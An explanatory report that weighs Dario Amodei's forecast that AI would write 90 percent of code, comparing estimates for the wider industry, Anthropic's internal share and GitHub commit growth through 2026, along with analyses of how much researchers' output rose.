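At the first deadline, 10 September 2025, AI was writing far less than 90 percent of the software industry's code, with estimates from around that time running from about 20 to 40 percent. At Anthropic, AI was probably writing about half of the merged code, and a larger share counting scripts and experiments. AI's share at Anthropic had probably passed 80 percent by the March 2026 deadline, and the company reported more than 90 percent for September 2026. Nobody has measured the share for all the world's code, but GitHub's growth suggests that AI could have been making 90 percent of the commits there by mid-2026.

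### The industry in September 2025

The big software companies were reporting that AI wrote roughly a quarter of their code. Google said in late 2024 that its share was above 25 percent. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" was probably "written by software". ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* quotes him and rounds this to about 30 percent written by AI.

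Nadella probably meant new code. Microsoft's repos, where it stores its code, hold decades of work from before AI could program, and AI could hardly have written a quarter of all that by April 2025. "Software" could also include older tools that generate code automatically, in which case AI's share was lower than the figure he gave.

The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the forecast in the first week of September, a few days before the six-month deadline. Claude gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production, meaning the code in products people use. The reporters took no measurements themselves, so these estimates are only as reliable as the surveys and Claude's reading of them.

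Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told the reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing or first drafting 90 percent of frontend code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was much lower for the backend systems behind it.

Later that month Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, wrote that AI had probably written more than 90 percent of one such project, an infrastructure component at his new company. Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*, thought this worth attention because such claims had until then come mostly from people selling AI tools. But Ronacher had recently started the component himself, and a new project is easier for an agent than a bank's twenty-year-old payment system. He also had to supervise the AI closely. When he asked for a rate limiter, which stops users from sending too many requests, the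 AI built one that worked but stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that keep many machines from retrying at the same moment. Ronacher thought these flaws were easy to fix for somebody who knew rate limiters but dangerous without that knowledge.

The only estimate based on the code itself comes from a study that *Science* published in January 2026. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the study's GitHub sample, AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. The study covers only public Python code. It must also have sampled code from well before publication, so it can't show how much AI was writing in January 2026.

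ITPro warned that measuring AI's share of code across many industries would be extremely hard. But if the forecast meant all code, it missed by a wide margin in September 2025, and an error of a few points in any of these estimates wouldn't change that.

### "Absolutely true"

In September 2025, Amodei defended the forecast by saying that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He said people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Redwood Research, which collected his statements, pointed out that 70% is very different from 90%.

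In an October interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant that the model was now writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said it was "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

That answer is compatible with a much lower company average. Suppose Anthropic had ten teams that each produced the same amount of code, and AI wrote 90 percent of the code on three teams and 35 percent on the other seven. AI's share for the whole company would be 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 35, or 51.5 percent.

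Many journalists reported only the first answer. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes Amodei as saying the claim was "absolutely true now", but in Redwood's transcript "now" is the first word of Benioff's question. The word matters somewhat, because a share that reached 90 percent in October would have missed the deadline by a month.

### Redwood's reply

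Redwood chose to count the lines of code that Anthropic merged as part of work its employees do or might otherwise have done. This excluded code that models produce during training, synthetic training data, and probably one-off scripts. It included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as employees do that kind of work. For example, Redwood would count a web page that an engineer had Claude build for browsing experiment results.

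Under this definition, Redwood estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of the code across Anthropic, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. It thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it counted all code that was even slightly useful, including single-use scripts. Because it counted only merged code, Redwood concluded that the forecast had probably not come true. It also rejected an Anthropic employee's claim of 90 percent, made at The Curve conference.

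Redwood based its estimate on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had published no measurement, so Redwood's 50 percent figure is an informed outsider's guess. Redwood asked the company to publish the number officially and explain how it had counted, and said it would believe a specific claim in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit a miss than by the miss itself, since he had an incentive to make both his forecast and AI progress look good.

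Redwood expected AI to reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the forecast. It also guessed that a full forecast of its own in March 2025 would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which means giving a little over twice as much probability to what actually happened. Redwood had interpreted Amodei as giving a 35 percent chance that AI would not reach 90 percent within six months, so it would have given that outcome a little over 70 percent itself, leaving a little under 30 percent for Amodei being right.

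Amodei has a decent case. He had never restricted the forecast to merged code, and Redwood itself thought AI's share might be near 90 percent if code was counted broadly enough. He also qualified his claim as soon as Benioff asked about it. But scoring the forecast as correct requires applying it only to Anthropic, counting throwaway code, and assuming that AI's share had reached 90 percent by 10 September. Amodei's own range of "70, 80, 90%" that month suggests he didn't know whether it had.

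### From "pretty much 100%" to over 80 percent

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he had not made even a small edit by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that, all written entirely by Claude. He put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". But in May, Anthropic measured Claude's share of its merged code at just over 80 percent.

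The share almost certainly didn't fall. Cherny seems to have been thinking about who still typed code, whereas Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude, out of a total that included code generated by other software. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Anthropic traced 82 to Claude and failed to trace another 7 that Claude had also written. Other software generated 8, and people typed 3. Anthropic would report 82 percent. Someone who asked what fraction of the lines written by either Claude or a person came from Claude would get 89 out of 92, or about 97 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

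Cherny was probably exaggerating too. In the same article, Nolan reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put AI's share at 70 to 90 percent for the company and about 90 percent for Claude Code's own code. If AI was writing 90 percent of the code on the product Cherny runs, it can't have been writing nearly 100 percent across the company on the same measure. He had stopped typing code himself, and perhaps most of the people he worked with had too.

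Anthropic also disclosed that Claude's share had been in the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025, weeks before Amodei made his forecast. This count may leave out code that engineers pasted in from a chatbot. Even so, if the forecast covered only Anthropic, he was predicting a very large change in six months rather than describing what his engineers were already doing.

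### Working backwards from the amount of code

Anthropic's June 2026 chart covers both deadlines, but it plots how much code each person merged, not how much of it Claude wrote. We can still use it to estimate a rough minimum for AI's share. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, when AI wrote very little. If people and ordinary software still produce no more than they did then, AI must have written everything above that level. So if output per person is now *M* times the old level, AI's share is at least 1 − 1/*M*.

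Kwa (2026), an analysis by a researcher at METR, gives multiples of 2.5 for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic gave 8 for the second quarter. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported a multiple of more than 45 relative to 2024 for the third quarter, taken from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

| Quarter | Code per person, as a multiple of the old level | Minimum AI share under this assumption |
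|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 | 60% |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 | 83% |
| April to June 2026 | 8 | 87.5% |
| July to September 2026 | more than 45 | about 98% |

The second-quarter result fits Anthropic's measurement of over 80 percent, since the company thinks its method undercounts. The first-quarter result suggests that AI was writing at least 83 percent of Anthropic's merged code around 10 March 2026, the date by which Amodei had said it might be writing "essentially all" code. It would be a stretch to call 83 percent "essentially all", though the true share could have been higher.

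This method is less useful for the September 2025 deadline because Kwa gives no multiple for that quarter and the calculation can only produce a minimum. If Claude had written all the code but engineers had merged no more than before, the multiple would be 1 and the minimum zero. The 60 percent for the following quarter does suggest that Redwood's estimate of 50 percent in October was reasonable, or perhaps slightly low.

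The latest row is harder to interpret. According to Europa Press, the prospectus also stated that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If that share was only just above 90 percent, the remaining tenth would be about 4.5 times as much code per engineer as each engineer used to write in total. Engineers who have mostly stopped typing didn't write that much, so either Claude's share was well above 90 percent or other software was generating a lot of the rest. The jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter is also so large that Anthropic may have changed how it counts.

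Even so, the prospectus is better evidence than anything Amodei said in an interview, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, had already reported the 90 percent figure in October, when Anthropic published the first version of the prospectus. On the Anthropic-only reading, AI was writing 90 percent of the code by September 2026 at the latest. It may well have reached that level in the spring, within or just after the period Redwood predicted, since the measured figure for May was an underestimate.

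In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI had collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of its research work and that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026, for Reuters). Neither figure is a share of code, though the first is easy to confuse with Amodei's 90 percent forecast.

### Whether Anthropic's researchers became much faster

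Redwood had guessed that even when AI wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader objected that Anthropic's engineers surely keep bad code out of the main codebase, and expected productivity to rise at least fourfold.

Kwa tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code increased researchers' output. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't helped with anything else. Under a standard economic formula, their output is then multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

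The estimate depends on the new code being as good as the old. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a figure Kwa takes from METR's first trial and calls "sketchy", the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. A more cautious model, in which AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, gives a gain of between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's overall guess was about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which Anthropic thought somewhat too high.

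Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. That doesn't contradict Kwa, because research at an AI company also depends on computing power. Kwa calculates that a 2.8-fold gain for researchers might speed up the whole process only about 1.8 times. So Redwood was probably a little too pessimistic about the engineers, but right that having AI write 90 percent of the code would not make them close to ten times as productive.

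### Everybody else's code

Cherny predicted in January 2026 that most of the industry would reach figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months". Google said in April that AI was generating 75 percent of its new code, three times the share it had reported in late 2024 but still short of 90 percent seven months after the first deadline. Because Google builds its own AI models and has every reason to use them, its figure makes it very unlikely that AI was writing essentially all code worldwide in March.

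Programmers elsewhere were adopting coding agents quickly. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with some agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But an agent may have made only one small change to a project, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

The strongest evidence that the all-code forecast has since come true is the growth in GitHub commits. GitHub had 275 million commits a week in mid-2026, up from an average of about 19 million a week in 2025. If people were still making 19 million a week and AI agents made the rest, AI accounted for 93 percent of commits.

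That would put the all-code forecast less than a year late, at least for commits on GitHub. It might be further off for lines of code, because some agents commit after every small step. Some of the new commits may also come from ordinary scripts rather than AI. And many companies keep their code on their own servers, where outsiders can't count it.
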